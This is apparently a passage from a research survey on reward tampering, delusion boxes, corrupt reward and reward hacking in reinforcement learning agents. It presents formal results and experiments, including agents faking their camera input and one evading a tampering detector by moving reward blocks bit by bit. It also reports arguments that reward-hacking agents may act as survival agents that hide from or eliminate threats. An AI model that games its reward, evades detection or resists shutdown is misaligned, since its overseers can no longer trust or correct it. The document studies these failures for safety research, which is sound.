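At the 2011 conference where Dewey presented the value learner, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a "delusion box" that sits between this world and the agent. At step *t* the inner environment produces an observation *o*<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>, and the box turns it into the observation *o<sub>t</sub>* that the agent receives:

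$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t), \qquad a_t = \langle d_t,\, a^e_t \rangle$$

The agent's action *a<sub>t</sub>* consists of a program, *d<sub>t</sub>*, which the box runs, and a second part, *a*<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>, which acts on the inner environment. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in the world reacts to what the agent does with the box.

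The delusion box stands for any means by which an agent could alter its own inputs, from hanging a photograph in front of its camera to reprogramming its hardware. Ring and Orseau do not tell their agent that the box exists. They assume that it has explored enough to consider the box as probable as their arguments require. Everitt and colleagues later generalized the box to a corruption function, which can also change rewards without any action by the agent.

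### Four agents and the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that all plan as AIXI does but differ in what gives them utility and in how heavily they weight later steps.

| Agent | Source of utility | Possible use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in each observation, from 0 to 1 | Replace the reward with 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Display the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
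| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | None, since it learns nothing about the world from its own program's output |

For the reward-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau derive a limit on how long it will leave the box alone. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box's existence, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists and at least 0 when it doesn't, so trying is worth at least *p*. If it doesn't try, it gets *r̄* when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't, so abstaining is worth at most *p r̄* + (1 − *p*). The agent is therefore sure to use the box once

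$$p > p\,\bar r + (1 - p), \quad\text{that is, once}\quad p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

With an average honest reward of 0.5, the agent uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. With an average of 0.9, it does so by the time it is 91% sure. An agent that earns more honest reward may wait longer, but only an agent that already gets the maximum reward at every step has nothing to gain from the box.

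The threshold can be much lower, because the derivation assumes the worst case for trying the box and the best case for leaving it alone. Suppose the agent expects the same honest reward, *r̄*, whether or not there is a box, and loses only 0.1 of reward by reaching for a box that isn't there. It then tries the box once *p* exceeds 0.1/(1.1 − *r̄*), which is 17% for an honest reward of 0.5 and 50% for 0.9.

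The goal-seeking agent can start using the box much earlier. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so the timing depends on how many steps sooner the box can fake success than the agent can achieve it. If faking success takes three observations and achieving it takes ten steps, the agent uses the box no later than when *p* exceeds 2<sup>3−10</sup>, or about 0.8%.

For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau rely on a result about universal prediction. A predictor makes roughly −log<sub>2</sub> *w* mistakes while learning an environment to which it initially gave weight *w*. If the true environment has weight 2<sup>−100</sup>, the agent will make about 100 mistakes in learning it. But all the environments with a delusion box might together have weight 2<sup>−20</sup>, in which case the agent will learn that it has a box of some kind after about 20 mistakes. It can avoid the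 remaining 80 by having the box show it something monotonous.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows the true environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This is a strange recommendation from the user's point of view, because an agent that works as designed still pursues nothing the user wants. For example, a knowledge-seeking kitchen robot would rather inspect the plumbing than wash the dishes.

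Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and the reasons for them "arguments", to distinguish them from rigorous theorems and proofs. This caution is more necessary for their conclusions about survival, which extrapolate from a special case, than for the reward-seeker's bound, which is two lines of algebra and holds whenever its assumptions do.

Ring and Orseau consider an agent whose code is stored in the inner environment, which can overwrite it. In a special case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always makes the box report a reward of 0. A reward-seeking agent that controls the box then receives a reward of 1 at every step until its code is replaced, and 0 afterwards. A survival agent, whose only goal is to preserve its code, has the same utility function, so the two behave identically. Ring and Orseau infer that real reinforcement learners with access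 to a delusion box may, under reasonable circumstances, act exactly like survival agents.

Hutter expected concern for survival to keep AIXI from hacking its reward, but here the agent hacks its reward and then has only survival left to work for. It remains dangerous because it only has to falsify one number, its reward, and can go on watching the world for threats. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its view of the world with a fake one, so it might first look for a safe place. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could find one by hiding, negotiating or eliminating whatever threatens it.

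Hutter's view seems to have changed. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which he published with Michael Cohen and Badri Vellambi in 2020, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking" and gives this as the reason AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks.

### Hibbard's reply: value the world, not the observation

Three of Ring and Orseau's agents use the box because their utility depends on what they observe. Bill Hibbard's *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes basing utility on the agent's model of the world instead. The agent learns this model from its history, and its utility function scores the state of the world according to the model. A chess agent of this kind values a winning position on the board. It gains nothing by tampering with its camera, because its model predicts that the camera would show a win while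 the board still showed a loss.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, explains why people don't become addicts. He avoids methamphetamine because his world model predicts that taking it would make him stop caring about his health and family, which he cares about now. Hutter had appealed to the long-run harm of drugs. Hibbard adds that it matters whether a person judges that harm by their present motives or by the motives the drug would produce.

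Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, reduced a version of this argument to a short calculation. They divide each state *s* into an inner state, here called *x*, such as the position on the chessboard, and a delusion *d*, which describes what the agent has done to its sensors. *B* stands for the agent's predictions about the results of action *a*. If the utility function *u* depends only on the inner state, then

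$$\sum_{x} u(x) \sum_{d} B(x, d \mid a) \;=\; \sum_{x} u(x)\, B(x \mid a)$$

The delusion drops out of the sum, so the agent gains nothing from it. If tampering can change a state's utility by at most a small amount ε, it can change an action's value by at most ε too.

The argument works only if the utility function does not itself reward tampering. A utility function over states of the world can still do so, because sensors are part of the world. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a function that assigns each state the value the sensor reports in that state. An agent with this function would set its sensor to the maximum. Hibbard told them that his model-based functions differ in spirit from their functions of the inner state, but they think that a similar argument applies to both. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues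 (2019) likewise credit Hibbard with solving the delusion box problem only in specific cases.

Someone also has to write the utility function in terms of the agent's own model. This may be feasible for chess, but it is much harder when the goal is vague, such as making people happy, or when the model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can interpret.

Hibbard concedes that the agent's model must be accurate, but replies that an inaccurate model would also cause much simpler serious failures. His example is a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair. This comparison understates the problem, because the person makes the mistake by chance, whereas an agent that compares many plans and picks the highest-scoring one will tend to pick plans that its model overrates.

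### Everitt and Hutter's reply: treat reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of rewards, which let users say how satisfied they are without writing a utility function. In what they call value reinforcement learning, the reward is evidence about an unknown utility function, much like the evidence in Dewey's value learner. Their agent acts only once. Its action leads to a state *s*, and the user's utility function assigns that state a true reward. The agent observes a reward *r*, which can differ from the true one if the agent has interfered with its sensor.

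Everitt and Hutter prove that this change alone doesn't affect the agent's choices, because an unrestricted agent of this kind ranks its actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does. Their example is a chess agent that can reach either a neutral position or a loss. It thinks there is a 2/3 probability that a loss is worth −1 to the user and a 1/3 probability that it is worth 1, while the neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose and set its sensor to 1, because when it sees that reward after a loss, it will conclude that losing was the goal of the game. The robot that pressures its user into asking for coffee has the same fault.

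The remedy is a restriction on what the agent may do. The agent has two kinds of belief about rewards. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that its sensor will show *r* in state *s*. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that *s* really deserves *r*, which is the total probability of all the utility functions that give *s* that value. An action *a* is permitted only if, for every reward *r* and every state *s*,

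$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The two beliefs must agree about every state the action might lead to. An agent that has fixed its sensor at 1 can be certain of seeing a 1, but it isn't certain that a lost game deserves a reward of 1. This disagreement rules out the action, so the designer doesn't have to list in advance which movements of a robot arm count as tampering. In the chess example, the agent can still lose, but only without tampering with its sensor. The value of such a loss is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

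Everitt and Hutter prove that under any permitted action the reward drops out of the agent's calculation:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,\,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s)$$

The agent now maximizes the average of the utility functions it considers possible, weighted by its present beliefs *C*(*u*). It can still learn from the reward it receives, but it can't expect an action to shift its beliefs in a particular direction. The paper compares this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks this rule.

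The result depends on substantial assumptions. *B* and *C* must agree in every state where the sensor is honest, and at least one action must satisfy the condition. To show that the agent also learns the right utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors are honest unless the agent deliberately interferes with them, which excludes ordinary faults. They did find a way to obtain *C* from *B* using a few states that the designers know to be honest. In a simulation with 20 states, seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The ordinary reinforcement learner always went to a state where the sensor showed the maximum reward regardless of the truth. Under most settings, the condition limited the restricted agent to honest states.

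The condition is also very strict, because it applies to every state with nonzero probability. AIXI's prior covers all computable environments, including some in which an ordinary chess move jams the reward sensor, so AIXI would probably have no permitted actions. Everitt and Hutter leave open whether the condition could hold only on average, and whether the result extends to agents that act more than once. The theorem also doesn't resolve the difficulty they found in Hibbard's argument. If the candidates include a function that values whatever the sensor shows, that function will fit every possible reward, tampered with or not.

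### What the agenda took from this work

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses very little of this work directly. Leike and colleagues cite Ring and Orseau once, for "the observation the reward model uses", in a list of the parts of the reward process that an agent might interfere with. They cite Hutter's book for halting oracles, not for the remark on hacking. They don't cite Hibbard or the paper on value reinforcement learning, though Everitt co-wrote that paper and Leike proofread it.

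The citation of Ring and Orseau passes the first test of inheritance, but the definitions match less clearly than they appear to. Their best-known result is about an agent that overwrites its reward. In the agenda's setup, the reward model computes the reward from observations, so the closer counterpart is their goal-seeking agent, whose utility function also takes observations as input and which fakes them to satisfy that function. The agenda lists only the possibility that an agent could interfere with the observations, which is clear without either result. Ring and Orseau add an argument that a capable agent would have a reason to interfere with them.

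Learning the reward function from a user does not remove the agent's reason to control its own inputs. Suppose a reward model scores a cleaning robot by its camera image, with 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one. A photograph of a clean room in front of the lens can produce the same image as a clean room. A reward model whose only input is the image must then give both the same score, however much training data it has.

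Corrections from the user are of limited help. A user who walks into the room will notice the photograph and can label the image 0. But if nine in ten such images come from rooms that are clean, the most accurate score for the image is 0.9, however the robot produced it. Putting up the photograph then earns the same score as cleaning and takes less time. The more often the robot does it, the more the corrections lower the score for real cleaning too. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter hope that users can correct a predictor that an agent has fooled, but this requires the predictor to have other information that distinguishes the photograph from a clean room.

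If a robot puts a photograph in front of its camera, a reward model given the complete history may detect this from video of the photograph approaching the lens or from the record of the robot's arm movements. But the model has to learn which movements count as interference, and someone has to recognize and label them. Ring and Orseau's agent poses the same difficulty, since nothing in its actions marks which part programs the delusion box. The photograph may also fool a user who judges the robot from the same video.

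Leike and colleagues expect reward tampering to need different remedies from reward gaming. They suggest that engineers might have to protect the reward model's software and hardware, and the feedback that trains it, instead of making the model more accurate. An agent that puts a photograph in front of its camera changes its own inputs without altering any of these.

Hibbard's idea is closer to what the problem requires, because a model of the world can represent the room and the photograph as separate things. Leike and colleagues recommend that agents learn a model of their environment and use the reward model to evaluate plans. But if the reward model scores predicted camera images, a plan that includes the photograph still gets a high score. They also claim that agents that plan with their current reward model have no incentive to change their reward function or manipulate the register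 that stores the reward, but they don't extend this claim to observations.

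## Corrupt reward and feedback on states the agent has not visited

Rewards can mislead an agent even when it has not interfered with anything, whereas a delusion box matters only if the agent uses it. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning boat would have, but lost every race. A year later Everitt and colleagues, including Hutter, Legg and Orseau, used a single mathematical model to describe design mistakes like this one, broken sensors and hijacked reward channels.

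### True and observed reward

The model, a corrupt reward Markov decision process, has a finite number of states and actions. Each state *s* has a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*), which is what the user intends, and a corruption function *C<sub>s</sub>* that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. On most of the race course, *C<sub>s</sub>* leaves the reward unchanged. In the lagoon, the true reward is 0 and the observed reward is high. In another example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in the shower *C<sub>s</sub>* maps every true reward to an observed reward of 1.

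Unlike AIXI, an agent in this model always knows which of finitely many states it is in. The results are therefore not theorems about universal agents, although several authors had worked on those. Like the theory of universal agents, though, they assume an agent with unlimited computing power and explicit beliefs about many possible worlds.

Corruption is harder to deal with than ordinary noise. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes training agents on the verdicts of an automated judge that sometimes passes failures and fails successes. Suppose the judge passes 90% of successes and 20% of failures. An agent that succeeds at a rate *p* then passes at a rate of 0.2 + 0.7*p*, and anyone who knows the two error rates can solve for *p*. This correction doesn't work for the shower, because the sensor there shows 1 every time.

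Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, which is the true reward the best policy for its world would have collected minus the true reward the agent collected. When the agent doesn't know which of many possible worlds it is in, they use its highest regret across those worlds.

### A world and its mirror image

If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can have a worst-case regret below half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

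1. Take any world, with true reward *Ṙ* and corruption function *C*.
2. In its mirror image, the true reward of each state is 1 − *Ṙ*(*s*), so the best states become the worst.
3. Give the mirror world the corruption function *C*<sup>−</sup><sub>s</sub>(*x*) = *C<sub>s</sub>*(1 − *x*), which undoes the flip. The observed reward is then *C<sub>s</sub>*(*Ṙ*(*s*)), exactly as in the original.
4. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. If it collects a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original, it collects *t* − *G* in the mirror image.
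5. Let *M* and *m* be the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original. The agent's regret there is *M* − *G*. In the mirror image the best possible total is *t* − *m*, so its regret is (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − *G*) = *G* − *m*.
6. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m* whatever the agent does, so one of them is at least half of that. Choosing the world where *M* − *m* is largest completes the proof.

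Suppose the robot's sensor shows 1 when it showers and 0.8 when it bakes cakes, and the robot has ten steps. In one possible world, showering is really worth 0 and baking 0.8. In another, showering is worth 1 and baking 0.2. A robot that only bakes has a regret of 0 in the first world and 8 in the second, while one that only showers has a regret of 8 in the first and 0 in the second. Dividing the time equally gives a regret of 4 in both worlds, and no other plan has a lower worst-case regret.

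Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. They see it as a reason to specify which kinds of corruption are possible.

### Why treating reward as evidence is not enough

Their next result is more surprising because its assumptions favor the agent. At most *q* states are corrupt, and the agent can travel between any two states and stay wherever it likes. Good states are also common. For example, at least half of the risky states are worth 1/2 or more. A state is risky unless the designers have ensured that its reward is accurate.

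"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" analyzes two Bayesian agents. One maximizes expected observed reward. The other uses observed rewards only as evidence and maximizes expected true reward, as Dewey's value learner and value reinforcement learning do in different ways. With *n* risky states, both agents can suffer an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step even if only two states are corrupt. This regret approaches the maximum of 1 as *n* grows.

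For example, suppose the sensors in six rooms show 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the second agent will prefer one, say the sixth. But the same readings would come from a world in which the sixth room is worth 1/6, the first is worth 1, and the other four sensors are accurate. In that world the agent settles in the sixth room and loses 5/6 at every step. With 100 rooms it would lose 0.99. Further visits don't help, because each sensor keeps showing the same number. If the agent's prior had favored another room, that room would be the worst in a different world with the same readings.

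This is a worst-case result, and it requires a prior that leaves the agent with one option it prefers to all others, as nearly all priors do. The second agent is doing as well as it can given its beliefs. If it already knew that water short-circuits sensors, it would keep out of the shower. The theorem shows that using reward as evidence does little to help an agent that doesn't know how observed reward relates to true reward. Value reinforcement learning avoided this difficulty only by assuming that ordinary sensor faults don't occur.

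### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn the reward for showering only in the shower, where its sensor doesn't work, so it can never check that reading against another. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. In state *s*, the agent sees a randomly chosen state *s′* and *R̂<sub>s</sub>*(*s′*), the reward that *s′* appears to have from *s*. If *s′* cannot be assessed from *s*, the reward entry is blank.

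Their smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. A corrupt state may give false information about either state's reward. Each pair in the table lists the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order, with a question mark for a blank.

| Kind of feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
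| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both states are corrupt, which the agent knows to be false. With ordinary feedback, the truth could also be (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt or (1, 1) if state 1 is. The agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both states to be corrupt.

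The general theorem says that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- the agent can observe its reward from a safe state, or
- the agent can observe its reward from more than 2*q* states, where *q* is the largest possible number of corrupt ones.

In the first case, the agent can trust the reward information it observes. In the second, it takes a majority vote. If up to three states may be corrupt and the agent gets reports about a reward from seven states, at least four reports are correct and agree with each other, so they form a majority. With only six reports, the vote could tie at three against three. When the true rewards are learnable, the average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximizes true reward falls to zero over time.

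The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and the finite time it guarantees can be very long. For a world with ten states, two actions and an expected journey of at most five steps between any two states, the bound in the proof is about 20 million steps. The bound is loose and based on an agent that moves at random.

A more important limitation is that the theorem assumes that whether feedback is corrupt depends on where the agent is when it receives it, not on which state the feedback describes. This assumption suits a faulty sensor. But if the user mistakenly thinks that the robot should shower, the robot will receive the same wrong answer in every room, and a vote among the answers will not correct it. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors of judgment probably need other assumptions.

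They consider stories and supervisor evaluations promising sources of feedback. Stories can describe almost any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere, and a supervisor can carefully evaluate situations while the agent is back in the lab. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because the robot learns only from what the human does in the current state. In their counterexample, the robot consistently misreads the human's actions in one of two states and learns nothing from the human's actions in the other. It wrongly concludes that the human prefers the corrupt state, and stays there.

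An agent also has to draw the right conclusion from decoupled feedback, which the ideal agents in the theorem do automatically. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models do. One of two buttons gives a point, and a scorekeeper reports the results. If the reports suddenly reverse, either the buttons have swapped roles or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and no number of further reports can settle which. One independently verified result can, and when Nik Khah added one, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 identified every lying scorekeeper. But it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when neither the buttons nor the reports had changed. The model, which is old by 2026 standards, had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so this error rate is weak evidence of what current systems can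 do when they can reason before answering.

### Choosing at random among good states

When decoupled feedback isn't available, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilization, an idea they take from Jessica Taylor. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from all those above a threshold δ, and stays there. Under the same favorable assumptions that left the Bayesian agents with an average regret near 1, the best threshold gives

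$$\text{average regret} \;\le\; 1 - \Big(1 - \sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\Big)^2$$

where |𝒮| is the number of states. With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97 and lets through roughly 32 states or more. The agent has about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one and otherwise gets at least 0.97, so its regret is at most about 0.06. If a quarter of the states are corrupt, the bound is 0.75 and guarantees little.

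Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizing agent would choose. However, the agent has to randomize over states rather than actions. If a hundred actions lead to the shower and one leads to the kitchen, an agent that picks actions at random will usually end up in the shower. The simple version also requires that the agent can collect high reward while standing still, which is impossible in a task like winning a boat race. For such cases the paper defines a more general agent, but it has weaker guarantees and the paper describes it as unsuitable for practical use.

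They tested the simple version on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles showed their true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. The table gives the average true reward.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (standard method) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
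| Q-learning with softmax exploration | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning observed a reward of about 0.92 per step throughout, because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agents did much better on average, but individual runs varied widely, as expected of an agent that makes a random choice and sticks with it.

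The one-goal results don't fit the agent's definition. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, the goal tiles and the corrupt tile, so the choice of threshold should make no difference. The expected true rewards are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72 for one, two and four goals. The measured values are close to these for two and four goals, but for one goal they are far below the expected value with the two higher thresholds. Everitt and colleagues do not explain why.

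### What the agenda calls off-policy feedback

Off-policy feedback is one of the agenda's ten approaches. Feedback on what an agent has done comes too late to prevent an unacceptable outcome, so the user needs a way to warn the agent beforehand. Leike and colleagues infer that the reward model must be accurate "on states the agent has never visited", and cite the 2017 paper there.

Feedback is decoupled when it is about a state other than the one the agent is in, whether or not the agent has visited that state before. Off-policy accuracy means that the reward model is right about states the agent hasn't visited. A robot in the kitchen whose owner tells it not to shower gets decoupled feedback, even if it has showered every day for a week. Conversely, a reward model trained only on ordinary feedback might generalize correctly to a bathroom the robot has never entered. The learnability theorem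 doesn't involve generalization, because the agent receives feedback on every state separately.

The agenda also leaves out the theorem's conditions, which concern safe states, a limit on how many states are corrupt, and the number of states from which the agent needs to receive feedback. Off-policy feedback therefore passes only the first of the three tests of inheritance. It has a citation, but its definition is different, and the case for warning an agent in advance would be just as strong without the theorem.

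Some of the agenda's practical suggestions are closer to the 2017 paper than the agenda's definition is. Users could anticipate pitfalls, judge hypothetical scenarios generated by a model of the environment, or give feedback in words, much as people learn from stories. Leike and colleagues expect generated videos of unfamiliar situations to miss important details or be incomprehensible, so they think language may be more feasible. They also recommend giving instructions in natural language through a "separate privileged channel" that is harder to fake than the agent's observations. A channel that the agent's surroundings cannot corrupt would serve the same purpose as a safe state.

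For the theorem to apply to a trained reward model, every situation that matters would need a label from a safe state or from more than 2*q* different states. A household robot can encounter far too many situations to label them all. Its designers would need a guarantee that labels carry over from one situation to similar ones, and nobody had such a guarantee for deep neural networks in 2018.

The training method would also have to take a majority vote among labels. Suppose a situation has seven labels, four correct 0s and three corrupt 1s. The majority vote is 0, but a model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average, 0.43. The training data would also have to record which state the agent was in when each label arrived, so that a hundred labels from one corrupt state don't outweigh the labels from all the other states.

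Human scores are rarely exact, so by the strict definition almost every label is corrupt. This problem is easier to fix, because if more than half the labels are within 0.1 of the true reward, the median is too.

The hardest requirement is that each label match the situation the agent was actually in. Reward modeling has the advantage that the robot's faulty reward sensor can't affect the scores of a user who rates recordings at a desk. But if a photograph of a clean room covers the robot's lens, the user will score the room in the photograph instead of the real one. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the agent can't be sure of its state, when there are infinitely many states, and when the agent's actions can change the corruption function. A robot that learns housework by reward modeling may face all three difficulties at once.

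### Rewards made of blocks

Everitt, Krakovna and Legg continued this line of work at DeepMind. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presented a 3D simulation in which the agent can tamper with its own feedback. Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the reward, and the agent can push the blocks or carry them away. A standard reinforcement learning agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples it should have been collecting.

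The mathematical model behind REALab extends the corrupt reward decision process by letting the agent submit a query at each step, such as an action it might take, and receive possibly corrupt feedback on it. In the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues likewise describe decoupled feedback as "feedback on hypotheticals". This description is closer to the agenda's use of the idea than the 2017 definition was.

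Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a training method for neural networks. In each state the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the user to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem to show that they must restrict the possible corruption, so they assume that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of any action the agent might ask about.

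Suppose an agent can either work, which the user rates 1, or tamper, which the user rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating comes back. If the agent asks about the action it takes, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so it learns to tamper. Suppose instead that it chooses the action it takes and the action it asks about independently, with equal odds. The rating for working is then 1 or 11, for an average of 6, and the rating for tampering is 0 or 10, for an average of 5. Working still scores 1 more on average because the bonus raises both averages by 5.

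The method can fail if tampering raises only the rating of tampering itself. If the agent were equally likely to tamper or work, asking about tampering would yield an average rating of 5, and asking about working only 1. If it tampered just 5% of the time, the average for tampering would be 0.5, and working would be rated higher. Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect the method still works when this kind of tampering is rare enough.

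They tested it in REALab on a task with small apples worth 1 each and a large apple, worth 10, behind a locked door. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored value was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
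| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with a reward channel out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows show results for one of the two learning algorithms tested. The other showed the same pattern, with higher rates of tampering. Decoupled approval led to about as much tampering as there was with the agent that had nothing to gain from the blocks, which presumably disturbed them by accident. The tampering detector had caught every case in a test on an earlier agent, but the new agent learned to evade it by moving the two blocks alternately, a little at a time.

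Most of the improvement came from the switch to approval, which cut tampering from 78% to 18% before decoupling was added. An agent that learns from approval is myopic. It takes the action with the highest rating now and doesn't try to create chances to tamper later. The user's rating therefore has to account for everything that will follow from an action. In the experiment, a neural network trained on the true rewards supplied these ratings. A human user would have to work out which actions lead to good results, and Leike and colleagues had claimed that sparing the user this work was one of the main advantages of reward modeling.

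### Later definitions of reward hacking

The number of corrupt states is a poor measure of how dangerous a faulty reward is. If the observed reward is always half the true reward, every state with nonzero reward is corrupt, yet an agent that maximizes one also maximizes the other. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a definition that avoids this problem by comparing policies. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the boat race, for example, circling earns a higher score than winning, but the designers prefer winning.

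*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the two main theorems about this definition. If the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, two reward functions that each distinguish between some policies are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. If the set of policies is finite, a reward function can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true one. The paper also reports that the second theorem needs an extra condition, which fails only in degenerate cases.

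A learned reward model will almost never rank every policy correctly, so by the first theorem it is practically guaranteed to be hackable. This makes the label "hackable" uninformative. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability doesn't show whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a more selective definition in 2024. It starts from a reference policy and a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose a robot's current routine earns a true reward of 6 and the best possible routine earns 10. If optimizing the proxy leads to a routine that earns 7, the proxy is flawed and may well be hackable in Skalse's sense, but this isn't hacking under Laidlaw's definition, which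 requires a result below 6. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves, under its assumptions, that the reward functions it repairs are not hackable.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) returns to the idea of preparing for many possible worlds. It trains a policy against every proxy that correlates strongly enough with the true reward, rather than just one. The required correlation serves the same purpose as the 2017 limit on corrupt states, because without some such restriction the mirror-image argument would apply again.

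Errors in a reward can also do harm without reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving a bad output a mediocre score, too low to make it the agent's final choice, can still stall training near that output. Long-run worst-case regret doesn't measure this delay.

Planning with a reward model, which Leike and colleagues recommend if the reward model is accurate off-policy, can also go wrong because of errors in the agent's predictions about its environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the same 2026 work, proves that such errors can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward function is perfect. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies can prevent reward hacking, but it does not in general prevent these reversals. For example, a robot that understands perfectly what its owner wants may still flood the bathroom if it wrongly predicts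 that the water will drain away.

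## Reward tampering: which parts of the reward process can be interfered with

The 2017 model of corrupt reward uses one function to represent everything that can go wrong between the user's intentions and the agent's reward. This is convenient for proving theorems, but an engineer can't use it to identify what to protect. A year later, Everitt and Hutter divided the reward process into components and looked for weak points in each. The agenda's account of reward tampering builds on their report.

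### An audit of the reward process

The audit starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The designer draws a node for everything the agent might influence, including the agent's own components if its surroundings can alter them, and then checks each node. For a function, such as the reward model, the designer asks whether it may be wrongly specified, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent or anything else could modify it. For a signal or state, such as a camera image, the designer asks whether it could be misleading and whether the agent could modify it in unintended ways.

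When the agent learns its reward function from a person, its actions affect its reward both through what it observes and through the training data the person supplies after observing the results. The designer wants the agent to influence its reward only by changing the state of the world, for example by cleaning a room, but the agent may also be able to affect the later nodes directly. The table gives Everitt and Hutter's examples for each node, with the agenda's name for the same target.

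| Node | How the agent could modify it | How it could go wrong unmodified | Target in the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | The agent bypasses the reward function it has learned and sets the signal to the maximum | A faulty reward model produces a misleading signal | Register holding the reward |
| Reward model | The agent writes its own software update, which always returns the maximum reward | The model has too few parameters to represent what the user wants | Code |
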